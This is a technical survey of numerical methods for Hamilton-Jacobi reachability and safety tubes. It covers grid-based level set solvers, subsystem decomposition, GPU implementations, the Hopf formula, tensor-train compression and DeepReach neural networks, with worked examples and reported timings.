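- **Ellipsoids** always need the same amount of memory. Sums and intersections of ellipsoids are not ellipsoids, however, so the method has to replace them with smaller ellipsoids at each step and loses accuracy.
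- **Support vectors** are the points of the kernel that lie farthest in chosen directions. The method finds each one by solving a convex optimization problem. The smallest convex set containing these points lies inside the kernel, and the planes that touch the kernel at them enclose it from outside.

The support vector method handled a six-dimensional model of the anaesthetic propofol in a child during a 90-minute operation. Three variables describe drug concentrations in the body and three approximate a delay in delivery. The calculation took 693 seconds on an ordinary computer of the time. The results showed that initial states with too little drug in the slowest-filling tissues are not viable, which supports the practice of giving a large first dose. A second example, a heated rod with temperatures at 20 points, has 20 dimensions, so a grid with only ten values per axis would need 10²⁰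 points.

These inner approximations are sound for the discrete-time model, but they can be very small. For the rod, Maidens and colleagues used 120 directions, 12 in each of ten planes. If the kernel were a ball, the convex hull of the 120 points would fill only about a billionth of it. More directions improve the approximation, but filling most of a rounded set in 20 dimensions takes an enormous number of them. The three algorithms also require linear dynamics, convex constraints and no disturbance.

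Later work relaxed some of these limits. Kaynama, Gillula and Tomlin (2014) developed inner and outer approximations for high-dimensional linear systems whose controllers hold each command for a whole interval. *A Modified Riccati Transformation for Decentralized Computation of the Viability Kernel* (2013) splits a linear system into smaller parts and treats the influence of one part on another as a disturbance. The resulting discriminating kernel lies inside the true viability kernel, so the approximation is again conservative.

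For nonlinear systems, Djeridane and Lygeros had already tried to replace the grid with a neural network in 2008. They trained it on scattered sample states to classify states as inside or outside the kernel. Unlike the inner approximations for linear systems, a trained classifier can include states outside the kernel as well as omit states inside it.

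## Computing the tube on a grid and checking it against known solutions

Solvers that store V on a grid are called level set methods because they locate the tube's edge as the level set V = 0. At each time step, the solver estimates the gradient p, evaluates the Hamiltonian H, and lowers V wherever H is negative.

### One time step

Along an axis with spacing Δx, every grid point has a neighbour on each side and therefore two slopes:

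p⁻ = (V(x) − V(x − Δx)) / Δx

p⁺ = (V(x + Δx) − V(x)) / Δx

The left and right slopes of V nearly agree where V is smooth but differ at a kink. For example, at the origin, V = |x| − 1 has a left slope of −1 and a right slope of 1.

The value at x depends on the values where the system is about to go, so the natural choice is the slope on that side. This rule is called upwinding. In a game it is circular, because the direction of motion depends on the best control and disturbance, and these depend on the slope. The Lax-Friedrichs Hamiltonian avoids the choice by using the average slope and adding a smoothing term:

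Ĥ = H(x, (p⁻ + p⁺)/2) + α (p⁺ − p⁻)/2

Here α must be at least the state's maximum speed along the axis. With several state variables, each axis has its own smoothing term. Each term acts like diffusion, raising V in valleys and lowering it on ridges.

Without smoothing, small ripples can grow until they hide the solution. Suppose a point always moves at speed 1, so that H = p, and each time step covers three quarters of a cell. With the average slope alone, a ripple that repeats every four cells grows by a factor of 1.25 per step, or about 87-fold in 20 steps. Adding smoothing with α = 1 makes the ripple shrink to 0.79 of its size at each step.

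Bui, Giovanis and colleagues (2022), in *OptimizedDP*, set out a simple version of the whole step. A first pass through the grid computes the slopes, the best control and H at every point, and records the range of slopes on each axis. A second pass finds α for each axis. The solver then takes the longest stable time step,

Δt = 1 / (α₁/Δx₁ + α₂/Δx₂ + …)

The time step must be short enough that the system cannot travel past the neighbouring grid points, because the solver uses only their values. In Air3D, a game between two aircraft, suppose both fly at 5 m/s and can turn at up to 1 radian per second, on a grid that extends 10 metres in each direction. With 101 points per axis, the step can be at most about 4.8 milliseconds, so a two-second horizon takes more than 400 steps.

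The simple slopes above have errors proportional to Δx. In 2005, Mitchell and colleagues used a more accurate weighted essentially non-oscillatory (WENO) scheme. On each side of a point, it computes three slope estimates from overlapping groups of neighbours and gives more weight to the smoother groups, so a kink inside one group has little effect on the result. Where V is smooth, the scheme is fifth-order accurate, meaning that halving the grid spacing divides the error by 32. For the time step, they used a Runge-Kutta method, which takes two or three trial steps and averages them so that no new ripples appear.

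To obtain the tube, the solver keeps the smaller of the old and new values at each point. This creates additional kinks, where Weekly and Bayen point out that WENO can't reach fifth-order accuracy. The solver also fills in values just beyond the edges of the grid, by wrapping around for angles and extrapolating for other variables.

### The accuracy test on Air3D

Mitchell and colleagues compared their computed tube for two identical vehicles with about 240,000 exact points from the reworked version of Merz's solution. The largest error was about one grid cell, and the average was less than 3 percent of a cell. If the cells were half a nautical mile wide, the largest error would be about half a nautical mile and the average less than 28 metres.

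As the grid spacing shrank, the average error shrank faster, and the largest error shrank almost in proportion to the spacing. Halving the largest error in three dimensions therefore takes about 16 times the computation, because it requires eight times as many grid points and twice as many time steps. The kinks are probably why a fifth-order scheme does no better.

This is strong evidence because the exact points come from following the players' best paths, not from another grid. The computed tube is still not a sound bound. Mitchell and colleagues designed the scheme to be as accurate as possible rather than to overestimate the tube, and they warn that "the error may be of either sign". The smoothing term can leave unsafe states out of the tube by raising V in a valley, or add safe states to it by lowering V on a ridge.

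An engineer could enlarge the tube by one cell as a precaution, but the one-cell figure was measured in a single game, Air3D. That game is an easy case because small errors in it don't grow exponentially. Mitchell and colleagues report similar or better accuracy on other examples, all in two or three dimensions.

Most systems have no exact solution, so developers compare one program with another. This can catch programming mistakes but not errors that both programs share. Weekly and Bayen solved Air3D with 51 points per axis and matched hj_reachability, a widely used library from Stanford, to within four cells out of about 11,200. On a four-dimensional pursuit game, however, their tube was 7.1 to 7.5 percent smaller than the library's.

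They traced the gap to two settings. The library extrapolated differently at the edges of the grid, which the capture set touches in this game, and it used a larger smoothing coefficient. When both settings matched, the tubes agreed to within 0.6 percent. There is no exact solution to show which of the original tubes was more accurate. The gap hardly changed between 31 and 51 points per axis, so someone refining the grid with only one of the programs would have had little reason to suspect it.

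### Splitting a system into subsystems

The cheapest way to handle more dimensions is to avoid a single large grid. Chen and colleagues worked out when several small calculations can replace it. Their simplest example is a car with constant speed v, position (pₓ, p_y) and heading θ, whose control is the turn rate u:

ṗₓ = v cos θ, ṗ_y = v sin θ, θ̇ = u

Neither pₓ nor p_y affects the other, so (pₓ, θ) and (p_y, θ) are each self-contained subsystems, although they share the heading θ and the control.

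Suppose the failure set is a square obstacle, so the car is inside it only if pₓ lies in one strip and p_y lies in another. To be outside the square at a given moment, the car only needs to be outside one strip, so a control that works for one subsystem is enough. A state is therefore in the square's backward reachable set exactly when it is in the backward reachable sets of both subsystems. With 251 points per axis, computing the set directly took about 80 minutes, while computing it from the subsystems took about 30 seconds and gave indistinguishable results.

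If failure instead means being in either strip, the car has to stay out of both with the same steering. Avoiding one strip may require a left turn and avoiding the other a right turn. Combining the two subsystem sets would then miss unsafe states. The difficulty disappears if each subsystem has its own control. Without disturbances, the results for backward reachable sets are:

| Task | Shared control | Separate controls |
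|---|---|---|
| Avoid being in both strips at once | Exact | Exact |
| Avoid being in either strip | Not recoverable | Exact |
| Reach either strip | Exact | Exact |
| Reach both strips at once | Not recoverable | Exact |

A disturbance that acts on both subsystems, such as wind, can make otherwise exact results conservative. Each subsystem's calculation uses the wind that is worst for that subsystem, but the real wind is the same for both.

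The exact results in the two "either" rows also hold for tubes. The square obstacle is harder, because the union of the backward reachable sets can leave out unsafe states. The intersection of the subsystem tubes leaves out none, because a car that cannot avoid entering the square also cannot avoid entering both strips. But the intersection can be much too large, because it includes states from which the car crosses the strips at different times and misses the square.

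The largest example is a ten-dimensional model of a hovering quadrotor that has to reach a target. It splits into subsystems of four, four and two dimensions that share no variables, controls or disturbances. With 50 points per axis, the three grids need about 12.5 million points in total, compared with almost 10¹⁷ for a single ten-dimensional grid.

### Dropping variables

Many systems don't split so neatly, because one part's motion depends on a variable in another. An engineer can drop that variable and treat it as a disturbance that may take any value in its range, which Bansal and colleagues describe as approximate decomposition. The error stays on the safe side because the disturbance can take every value the real variable can. Mitchell and colleagues make the same point about projecting a tube onto several lower-dimensional spaces, where any error makes the tube larger.

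Dropping a state variable can greatly enlarge the computed tube. Suppose we drop the braking car's speed and know only that it lies between 0 and 12 m/s. For a horizon of 2.4 seconds, the tube then contains every state within 28.8 metres of the wall. The true braking distance is 14.4 metres at 12 m/s and only 0.4 metres at 2 m/s. The approximate tube also keeps growing with the horizon, because the calculation no longer includes braking.

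### Starting from an earlier solution

When the brakes wear or the wind picks up, the old value function may be close to the new one. Herbert, Ghosh and colleagues (2019) studied starting the solver from an old solution instead of from g in *Reachability-Based Safety Guarantees using Efficient Initializations*. Their results apply to the infinite-horizon tube and do not account for numerical error.

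Such a warm start provably never converges to a value above the true one, so the resulting tube contains the true tube. The result is exact if the starting function lies on or above the true value everywhere. An old value function meets this condition when the problem has since become harder, through a larger failure set, a weaker control or a stronger disturbance. For example, if the car's brakes weaken from 5 to 4 m/s², the old value s − v²/10 is never below the new one, s − v²/8.

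If the brakes improve instead, the old function starts too low, so the solver must cap V at g rather than at its previous value to let V rise. V can still get stuck where its slope is zero. In one deliberately bad case, the final tube covered the whole state space. Herbert and colleagues found such failures hard to produce, and most of their starting functions led to the exact solution.

It is safe to stop early if the solution rises toward the true value, because it is then conservative at every step. A solution that falls toward the true value can leave out unsafe states until it converges.

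The savings from a warm start were uneven. For a two-dimensional system, it cut the time from 21.4 to 7.7 seconds when the disturbance grew stronger. When the disturbance weakened again, a warm start took 11.7 seconds and an ordinary one took 6.0. For the ten-dimensional quadrotor, split as before, a warm start cut the time from 3.7 to 2.8 hours with a heavier load and stronger wind, but made almost no difference with a lighter load and weaker wind. Warm starts can save time, but not nearly enough to offset the exponential growth in computation as dimensions are added.

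Storage is a separate problem, because each horizon needs its own copy of V. *An Improved Level Set Method for Reachability Problems in Differential Games* (Liao, Liang and colleagues, 2021) instead stores the time needed to reach a target from each state. The states with a time of at most T form the tube for horizon T, so one function covers every horizon up to a chosen maximum. Unlike V, however, this time can be discontinuous, which reduces accuracy.

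### How many dimensions a grid can handle

In 2005, Mitchell and colleagues could examine systems with one to three dimensions interactively. Systems with four or five were slow but feasible with enough memory. They released their solver as a Matlab toolbox, ToolboxLS. Mitchell (2007) writes in *A Toolbox of Level Set Methods (version 1.1)* that its algorithms work in any number of dimensions, given enough computing resources. In *Exact and Efficient Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Decoupled Systems*, Chen and Tomlin (2015) still described problems with about five dimensions as intractable.

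Part of the cost came from the software. ToolboxLS stores every intermediate quantity, such as each slope and each velocity, as an array the size of the whole grid. OptimizedDP computes the new value at each point directly, without these arrays, and spreads the points over all processor cores. Bui and colleagues compared the two on a 16-thread desktop processor, using first-order slopes:

| Grid | OptimizedDP | ToolboxLS |
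|---|---|---|
| 100³ | 0.56 seconds | 3.8 seconds |
| 60⁴ | 19 seconds | 196 seconds |
| 40⁵ | 7 seconds | 223 seconds |
| 25⁶ | 24 hours | Not possible |

The times don't rise steadily because each row uses a different system. The six-dimensional example is an underwater vehicle in waves. Bui and colleagues consider six dimensions the practical limit for a computer with 32 gigabytes of memory. At 8 bytes per value, adding a seventh variable with 25 grid points would bring a single copy of V to 49 gigabytes.

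Twenty-five points per axis is also very coarse. Along a 20-metre position axis, the points are more than 80 centimetres apart, and an error of one cell could matter a great deal to a small vehicle.

### Real-time solvers on graphics processors

A solver can update all grid points at the same time, which suits graphics processors. BEACLS, a C++ version of the Matlab tools, used them in 2017, and *LevelSetPy* (Molu, 2025) presents a Python package that also uses them. Both the 2005 solver and LevelSetPy combine upwind slopes, a Lax-Friedrichs Hamiltonian and Runge-Kutta time steps. Weekly and Bayen's 2026 solver uses the same methods, with fifth-order WENO slopes, so its speed comes from the programming and the hardware.

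They merged all the work of each Runge-Kutta stage into one operation on the processor, which avoids writing intermediate results to memory. They also rearranged the WENO formula so that it needs one division instead of 13. For their systems the top speeds are known in advance, so the program computes the time step once and not at every stage. With 32-bit numbers, the times for a complete solution were:

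| System | Grid | Workstation | Embedded computer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle drifting in constant wind | 200² | 6.8 ms | 18.6 ms |
| Vehicle drifting in uneven wind | 200² | 13.6 ms | 37.1 ms |
| Air3D | 51³ | 8.9 ms | 28.9 ms |
| Air3D | 101³ | 102 ms | 355 ms |
| Four-dimensional pursuit | 31⁴ | 16.4 ms | 53.9 ms |
| Four-dimensional pursuit | 51⁴ | 222 ms | not given |

The workstation has an NVIDIA RTX 4000 Ada graphics card, and the embedded computer is an NVIDIA Jetson AGX Thor, which is small enough for a robot to carry. On the workstation, the solver was 5.9 to 17.5 times as fast as hj_reachability at the same precision.

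These computation times matter because a robot that can recompute its tube many times a second can use its latest estimates of friction or wind, while a tube computed before the mission relies on values assumed beforehand. The guarantee still depends on those estimates, and only coarse grids are fast enough to recompute the tube this often.

Weekly and Bayen demonstrated repeated solving in a simulation of six quadcopters fighting wildfires in a 20-by-20-kilometre region. Ten times a second, the program calculated which aircraft could reach each place soonest in the changing wind, taking 4 milliseconds each time. It used a two-dimensional grid and first-order slopes, and it assigned aircraft to fires rather than preventing collisions. Weekly and Bayen have not yet compared a continually updated tube with one computed in advance as safety filters in conditions that change during the mission,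 which they call the most direct test of their central idea.

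## Computing the tube without a grid: the Hopf formula and tensor decompositions

A safety filter needs V only at the state the vehicle is in, but a grid solver has to compute it everywhere, because each value depends on its neighbours. For some systems, a formula that the mathematician Eberhard Hopf published in 1965 gives V at a single state directly:

V(τ, x) = max over p of { x·p − g*(p) + τH(p) }

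The vector p has one component for each state variable. The function g* is the convex conjugate of the failure function g:

g*(p) = max over y of { p·y − g(y) }

The convex conjugate of g can be infinite for some p, and such p never attain the maximum in the formula. The formula requires g to be convex and the Hamiltonian H to be continuous and to depend on p alone (Darbon and Osher, 2016, *Algorithms for Overcoming the Curse of Dimensionality for Certain Hamilton-Jacobi Equations*). A convex g makes the failure set convex, so a single round obstacle qualifies but the region outside a traffic lane does not. H depends on p alone when the system's velocity depends only on the inputs.

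In the Hopf formula, x·p − g*(p) is the highest plane with slope p that stays on or below g. A convex function equals the highest of these planes at every point, so the formula returns g at τ = 0. Since a plane has the same slope everywhere, the Hamilton-Jacobi equation raises or lowers the whole plane at the constant rate H(p). The formula moves every plane for a time τ and takes the highest one at x.

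Each moving plane starts at or below g and obeys the same equation as V, so it never rises above V. Any p therefore gives a lower bound on V. If the expression is positive for some p, the control can keep the system out of the failure set at the final moment. A search that misses the best p can only make a safe state look unsafe. With a convex goal, control and disturbance swap roles and the control tries to make V negative. Missing the best p is then dangerous, because an estimate of V that is too low can indicate that the control can reach the goal from a state where the disturbance can prevent it.

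### A ball in any number of dimensions

Suppose a point moves in n dimensions with ẋ = u + d, where the control u can push it in any direction at a speed of up to 1, and the disturbance d at up to 2. Then H = |p| − 2|p| = −|p|. Failure means being within r of the origin, so g = |x| − r.

The conjugate is the largest value of p·y − |y| + r. If |p| ≤ 1, the best choice is y = 0, which gives g* = r. If |p| > 1, moving y farther out in the direction of p increases the expression without limit, so g* is infinite. This leaves

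V(τ, x) = max over |p| ≤ 1 of { x·p − r − τ|p| }

The best p points in the direction of x. If its length is q, the expression equals q(|x| − τ) − r. The best length is 1 when |x| > τ and 0 otherwise, so

V(τ, x) = max(|x| − τ, 0) − r

With r = 1, τ = 2 and |x| = 2.5, V is −0.5, so the state is inside the tube. Once |x| is known, the calculation is the same for any dimension n.

Darbon and Osher use ½(|x|² − 1) as the starting function for a ball of radius 1, because its smoothness suits their solver. At the same state this gives V = ½ · 0.5² − ½ = −0.375, which is no longer a distance but has the same sign.

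### When the formula gives the tube

The formula solves ∂V/∂τ = H, so it yields the backward reachable set. In the ball example, this set is also the tube, because the disturbance is strong enough to hold the point inside the failure set once it gets there. In general, the two coincide if H(p) ≤ 0 for every p, since min(0, H) then equals H.

If the control is stronger, the set shrinks but the tube does not, as in the one-dimensional example with D = 0.5. Darbon and Osher derive this shrinking in any number of dimensions for a unit sphere whose surface moves inward at speed 1, so it vanishes after one unit of time.

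For systems whose velocity depends only on the inputs, the remedy is to replace H(p) with min(0, H(p)), the Hamiltonian that the freezing input produces. This Hamiltonian is continuous and depends only on p, so the Hopf formula still applies and gives the tube.

### Linear systems

In most vehicles, the state's rate of change depends on the state itself, since speed is part of the state and determines how fast position changes. If this dependence is linear, a change of variables removes it. Darbon and Osher consider systems ẋ = Mx + N(s)β, where M is a fixed matrix, N(s) can change with the time s, and β is the input. They replace x by z = e^(−sM)x, which changes only when an input acts. Apart from a fixed matrix factor, z is the state the system would reach at the end of the horizon if all inputs were zero from time s onward. This predicted final state can still serve as the new variable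 if M changes with time.

Suppose an object is 10 metres from an obstacle at the origin and approaches it at 3 m/s, with two seconds left. Without inputs it would end up 4 metres away. Let the disturbance be able to accelerate it by 1 m/s² more than the control can counteract. An acceleration matters more the earlier it acts, because the resulting speed has longer to change the position. With σ seconds left, each unit of acceleration moves the final position at a rate of σ, and over the whole horizon this adds up to τ²/2, or 2 metres. For an obstacle of radius 1,

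V = max(|s + vτ| − τ²/2, 0) − 1 = 4 − 2 − 1 = 1

where s is the position and v the velocity. The object is outside the set for this horizon. In the general formula, τH(p) becomes the integral of H(σ, p) over σ from 0 to τ.

For linear systems, the backward reachable set and tube differ again. If the same object approached at 10 m/s, it would drift to 10 metres beyond the obstacle and V would be 7, even though it passes through the obstacle after about one second. The substitution min(0, H) doesn't help here, because the failure set moves in the new variables. One can evaluate the formula for many horizons and keep the smallest value, but this gives the union of the backward reachable sets, which can leave out unsafe states when the control tries to avoid failure. When the target is a goal, the union is conservative, because any state that can reach the goal at one fixed time can also reach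 it within the horizon.

### What one query costs

Instead of solving for all states at once, the Hopf formula solves a separate optimization for each state of interest, with as many unknowns as the system has state variables. These optimizations are independent, so they can run in parallel. When V has a gradient at the chosen state, the optimal p is that gradient, and a safety filter can use it to pick the safest control.

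Darbon and Osher split the optimization into a part with g* and a part with H, each of which is easy to optimize alone. Their algorithm keeps two copies of p and updates one copy for each part, with a penalty for any difference between them. A third variable accumulates the remaining difference and pushes the copies together. For common Hamiltonians such as a sum of absolute values, one of the updates takes a single pass through the components. It moves each component toward zero by a fixed amount, or sets it to zero if it is already closer than that.

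They timed combinations of starting functions and Hamiltonians on one core of a laptop, averaging over a million random states and times for each. The fastest and slowest cases took:

| State variables | Fastest case | Slowest case |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.064 microseconds | 20 microseconds |
| 8 | 0.070 microseconds | 109 microseconds |
| 12 | 0.087 microseconds | 324 microseconds |
| 16 | 0.092 microseconds | 692 microseconds |

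When the number of variables rose from 4 to 16, the slowest case took 35 times as long. A grid with 101 points per axis would grow by a factor of about 10²⁴ over the same range. Darbon and Osher describe the growth in run time as apparently polynomial, based on these tests rather than a proof. In one of the slower cases with 16 variables, using all the cores of a 16-core computer cut the average time per query from 324 to 22 microseconds.

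Even the slowest of these times would be short enough for a controller that acts a thousand times a second. At the slowest eight-variable rate, computing a two-dimensional slice of the tube with 100 × 100 points takes about a second, but filling an eight-dimensional grid with 101 points per axis would take more than 30,000 years. The formula therefore avoids exponential growth in computation only when it is evaluated at a limited number of states.

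The test problems are also simple. The inputs set the velocity directly, regardless of the state, and all serve the same objective. In the fastest case, the solution has a closed form. The timings are good evidence that the optimization is fast when it is convex, but they don't cover a vehicle with an opponent.

### Opponents and missed maxima

With both a control and a disturbance, H is typically the difference of two convex functions, and the optimization can have several local maxima. *Algorithm for Overcoming the Curse of Dimensionality for Certain Non-convex Hamilton-Jacobi Equations* (Chow, Darbon and colleagues, 2016) extended the method to this case. In one two-dimensional example, one player moves a point vertically and the other moves it horizontally. If the control moves it vertically and both speeds are at most 1, then H = |p₂| − |p₁|.

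Suppose the point is at (1, 0.1) with half a second left, and failure means being within 0.7 of the origin. The disturbance can reduce the horizontal distance to 0.5. The control can raise the point to a height of 0.6, where it ends 0.78 from the origin, or lower it to −0.4, where it ends 0.64 away. Each choice corresponds to a local maximum of the Hopf expression, with values of about 0.08 and −0.06. A solver that converges to the lower maximum classifies the state as unsafe, although moving up avoids failure.

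Chow and colleagues use a similar splitting algorithm, but in one of its updates the components of p move away from zero instead of toward it. At exactly zero both directions are equally good, which can make the iteration unstable, so they modify the update there. They state that the algorithm provably converges to a stationary point, where no small change in p brings a first-order improvement. The proof requires a sufficiently large penalty and a sufficiently smooth g*, and the g* for the signed distance to a ball is not smooth enough. They observe, but do not prove, that the algorithm usually finds the global optimum. They report that the problems appear to have few stationary points and that most starting guesses lead to the best one.

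For linear systems, the Hamiltonian also depends on the time remaining. Chow, Darbon and colleagues (2017), in the *Journal of Scientific Computing*, approximate the integral over time with a sum and optimize one component of p at a time. They recommend trying several starting guesses in case the search ends at a local optimum. The method uses a grid only in time, and a finer grid reduces the error.

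When the Hamiltonian is nonconvex and changes over time, even the global optimum of the Hopf formula can give the wrong value unless a further condition holds. In the earlier example with the ball of radius 1, suppose the point starts at the origin with four seconds left. The disturbance is stronger by 1 for the first two seconds, and the control is stronger by 1 for the last two. The disturbance can hold the point at the origin at first, but the control then moves it 2 away, so the true V is 1. In the formula, the two periods cancel, so the integral is zero and V comes out as −1. This is again too low, because every plane is still a lower bound. The formula is exact if the control is stronger first and the disturbance afterward.

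Having several obstacles can cause an error in the opposite direction. The failure function for two round obstacles is the smaller of two convex functions, which isn't convex. Darbon and Osher solve the problem for each obstacle separately and take the smaller value at each state. This is exact if all inputs are chosen to reach the obstacles. If a control is chosen to avoid them, the result can be too high, because the manoeuvre that avoids one obstacle may lead into the other.

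### Nonlinear systems

When the Hamiltonian depends on the state, the slope of a plane no longer stays constant. Chow, Darbon and colleagues (2017) proposed following the state and the slope together in *Algorithm for Overcoming the Curse of Dimensionality for State-dependent Hamilton-Jacobi equations*. Their algorithm starts with a guess for the slope at the queried state and integrates two sets of ordinary differential equations, one for the path and one for the slope along it. It then uses the result to evaluate a generalized Hopf expression and improves the guess. The unknown is still one vector with n components, whereas a direct search over control signals would need many values for every moment.

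They could prove this formula only under restricted assumptions, including a single player, smooth functions and discrete time steps. For more general problems, they conjectured that it holds up to some limited horizon. They point to later work by other mathematicians that proves the conjecture more broadly, including some special cases with two players. The algorithm can check a candidate by testing whether the slope at the end of the path matches the slope of g there, and it restarts from a new random guess if they differ. An arbitrary guess is no longer guaranteed to give a lower bound on V, so an undetected error could make the computed value too high or too low.

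A more cautious approach keeps the linear formula and treats the nonlinearity as a disturbance. Suppose the true dynamics contain sin θ and the linear model uses θ. As long as the angle stays within 0.5 radians, the two differ by at most 0.021. With an added disturbance of up to that size, the linear model can reproduce every motion of the real system in that range. The linear game assumes the disturbance works toward failure, so if the control can avoid failure there, it can also avoid it in the nonlinear system. Sharpless, Chow and Herbert developed this approach in *Conservative Linear Envelopes* (2024) and applied it to a pursuit game with five vehicles and 15 state variables, far more than a grid can handle.

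This approach is pessimistic, and the pessimism grows quickly with the size of the region. Within 1 radian the difference between θ and sin θ reaches 0.16, about eight times as much. In the game, the error can also take its worst value at every moment, although the real error is a fixed function of the angle. The guarantee holds only if the system can't leave the region where the error bound is valid. When the task is to avoid failure, this treatment of the nonlinearity and a missed maximum both err on the safe side, but taking the union over horizons can still leave out unsafe states.

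Better coordinates can reduce the nonlinearity. Sutavani and Vaidya (2026), in *Spectral Koopman-Hopf Formula for Reachability with Adversary*, use Koopman eigenfunctions, functions of the state that grow or decay at a constant rate when no input acts. In these coordinates, the uncontrolled motion of a nonlinear system is exactly linear. Sharpless and others combined Koopman methods with the Hopf formula in 2023 by mapping the system into a space with more dimensions. Sutavani and Vaidya's method can keep the original number of dimensions, although extra coordinates improve the approximation.

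The effect of the inputs still depends on the state in the new coordinates. Sutavani and Vaidya either replace this effect with its average over sampled states, which gives an approximation that can err in either direction, or bound it from above and below. Because the target is a set the system is trying to reach, using the lower bound for the control and the upper bound for the disturbance gives an inner approximation of the backward reachable set, and swapping the bounds gives an outer one.

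They compared both versions with a grid solution for a two-dimensional system whose eigenfunctions have known formulas. The averaged version agreed well with the grid, and the grid's set lay between the two bounds. But the bounds are loose because they allow each input's strength to vary by a factor of three. In theory, the control can reach the goal from every state in the inner set. That guarantee also requires finding the global maximum in the Hopf formula, since missing it would enlarge the set.

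For a robot arm with two joints and four state variables, Sutavani and Vaidya had to estimate the eigenfunctions from simulated trajectories. On the slice they compared, the averaged method gave a larger set than the grid. When the target is a goal, overestimating the set is unsafe because the disturbance may be able to prevent success from the extra states. Sutavani and Vaidya attribute the difference to the estimated eigenfunctions, the averaging and errors in the grid solution.

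The arm with three joints and six state variables had no reference solution, because the grid solver ran out of memory with 21 points per axis, or 86 million points in total. OptimizedDP has solved a six-dimensional problem on a grid of 244 million points. The memory failure was therefore due more to the older toolbox used for the arm than to a limit of grids, and a comparison in six dimensions would have been possible.

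### Compressing the grid

Tensor methods keep the grid but don't store every value on it. A tensor is a table with any number of indices, so the values of V on an n-dimensional grid form a tensor with n indices. The tensor-train format writes each entry as a product of small matrices:

V(i₁, i₂, …, iₙ) ≈ G₁(i₁) G₂(i₂) … Gₙ(iₙ)

The matrix Gₖ(iₖ) depends only on the grid position along axis k. The first matrix is a row and the last is a column, so the product is a single number. The matrices in between are r × r, where r is the rank. With N points per axis, the format stores about n·N·r² numbers, compared with Nⁿ for the full grid.

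Evaluating the product from left to right carries r numbers from each variable to the next. Computing |x|² = x₁² + x₂² + … + xₙ² requires carrying only two numbers, the sum so far and a constant 1, so the rank is 2 in any dimension. With ten variables and 101 points per axis, the tensor train needs about 4,000 numbers, while the full grid has 10²⁰ points. At rank 10 it would need about 100,000 numbers, and at rank 100 about 10 million, which take up only 81 megabytes.

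The computer must solve for V without writing out the full table. It starts from a compressed guess and computes updated values only along selected lines of grid points. It builds a new tensor train from these values, discards the parts that contribute least, and repeats the process until V converges. The number of states it evaluates in each round also grows roughly as n·N·r².

Gorodetsky, Karaman and Marzouk used this approach in *High-Dimensional Stochastic Optimal Control Using Continuous Tensor Decompositions* (2018), with functions of one variable in place of the columns of grid values. Their examples include a six-dimensional quadcopter manoeuvre and a seven-dimensional model of an aircraft landing on a perch, and they flew a quadcopter with a controller computed this way. In some examples, they estimated savings of up to ten orders of magnitude compared with an ordinary grid. In *Tensor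 Decomposition Methods for High-Dimensional Hamilton-Jacobi-Bellman Equations* (2021), Dolgov, Kalise and Kunisch alternated between computing the value function of a fixed controller and improving the controller. They stabilized systems with about a hundred variables, obtained by discretizing a partial differential equation.

These problems suit the format because their value functions are smooth. When a linear system has a quadratic cost, the value function is also quadratic, and its rank is at most n/2 + 2 for n variables, or 52 for a hundred. Gorodetsky and colleagues consider random noise instead of an adversary, and the noise smooths the value function by averaging over nearby outcomes.

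A tube usually has kinks, and kinks that run diagonally to the axes raise the rank. Take two vehicles at positions x₁ and x₂ on the same road. The natural failure function is |x₁ − x₂| − r₀, where r₀ is the smallest safe distance. The table of values |x₁ − x₂| on an N × N grid has full rank N, so an exact tensor train saves nothing. An approximation can drop small terms, but the k-th term shrinks only as 1/k², while for very smooth functions it shrinks exponentially.

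The choice of function and coordinates can help. The function (x₁ − x₂)² − r₀² has the same failure set and a rank of only 3. Written in terms of the distance between the vehicles, the problem has one variable and needs no compression. But V can still develop kinks when the starting function is smooth, and these rarely line up with the axes. The dimensions reached in smooth optimal control are therefore weak evidence of how many dimensions a tensor train could handle for a tube with an adversary.

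The errors are also hard to control at individual states. The usual way to compress a tensor train limits the root-mean-square error over the whole grid. On a six-dimensional grid with 101 points per axis, a root-mean-square error of one millimetre would in principle allow an error of a kilometre at a single point. Even if each compression added at most one millimetre of error at every point, the errors could add up to 40 centimetres over 400 time steps. The errors can have either sign, so a compressed tube can contain false-safe states unless someone bounds the error separately.

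## Neural networks trained on the Hamilton-Jacobi equation: DeepReach and its successors

DeepReach replaces the grid with a neural network that takes the state x and the remaining time τ as inputs and returns V. In 2020, Bansal and Tomlin used three hidden layers of 512 units, so each extra state variable adds only 512 weights. Good weights are hard to find because in high dimensions there are usually no correct values of V to train on.

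### Training on the equation itself

DeepReach uses the Hamilton-Jacobi equation in place of correct values. Each training step works as follows:

1. Draw 65,000 random states, each with a random τ.
2. Compute the network's value V at each of them, along with its time derivative ∂V/∂τ and its gradient p.
3. Use p to compute the Hamiltonian H.
4. Compute the residual, max{∂V/∂τ − H, V − g}, which is zero for the true value function.
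5. Change the weights slightly so that the average size of the residual falls.

A grid solver estimates slopes from neighbouring points. A network is a chain of simple functions, so the chain rule gives its exact derivatives at any single state. For most mechanical systems, H then has a simple formula. In Air3D, if both vehicles can turn at a rate of up to ω, it is

H = p₁(−v₁ + v₂ cos φᵣ) + p₂v₂ sin φᵣ + ω|p₁yᵣ − p₂xᵣ − p₃| − ω|p₃|

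The first absolute value comes from the best turn of the first vehicle, and the second from the most harmful turn of the other.

A network can have a small residual and still be wrong. For example, a constant function that never exceeds g has a residual of zero everywhere. The training loss therefore has a second term for the difference between V and g at τ = 0. A factor λ balances the two terms.

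Training moves outward from τ = 0. For Air3D, the network first learns g for 10,000 steps, and then the range of τ grows steadily from zero to the full horizon over the next 100,000. This order matters because V at any τ depends on V at slightly smaller τ, just as in a grid calculation. In *Bridging Model Predictive Control and Deep Learning for Scalable Reachability Analysis*, Feng, Qiu and Bansal (2025) removed the schedule from a later version of the method. The share of states they could certify as safe fell to zero for both a quadrotor with 13 state variables and a racing car with seven.

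### Why the network uses sines

Each unit in a network applies a simple nonlinear function, called its activation. The most common, ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero. A ReLU network's output is piecewise linear, so its slope is constant on each piece and jumps between pieces. Such a network can approximate V closely and still have inaccurate slopes, and the Hamilton-Jacobi equation constrains the slopes. DeepReach uses sine activations instead. The derivative of a sine is a shifted sine, so the network's slopes can vary as smoothly as its values.

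A smooth activation function does not by itself make the network accurate. Bansal and Tomlin also trained networks on Air3D with ReLU and with two smooth activations, tanh and sigmoid, using five random starting points for each. These networks had mean squared errors about ten times as high as those with sine activations.

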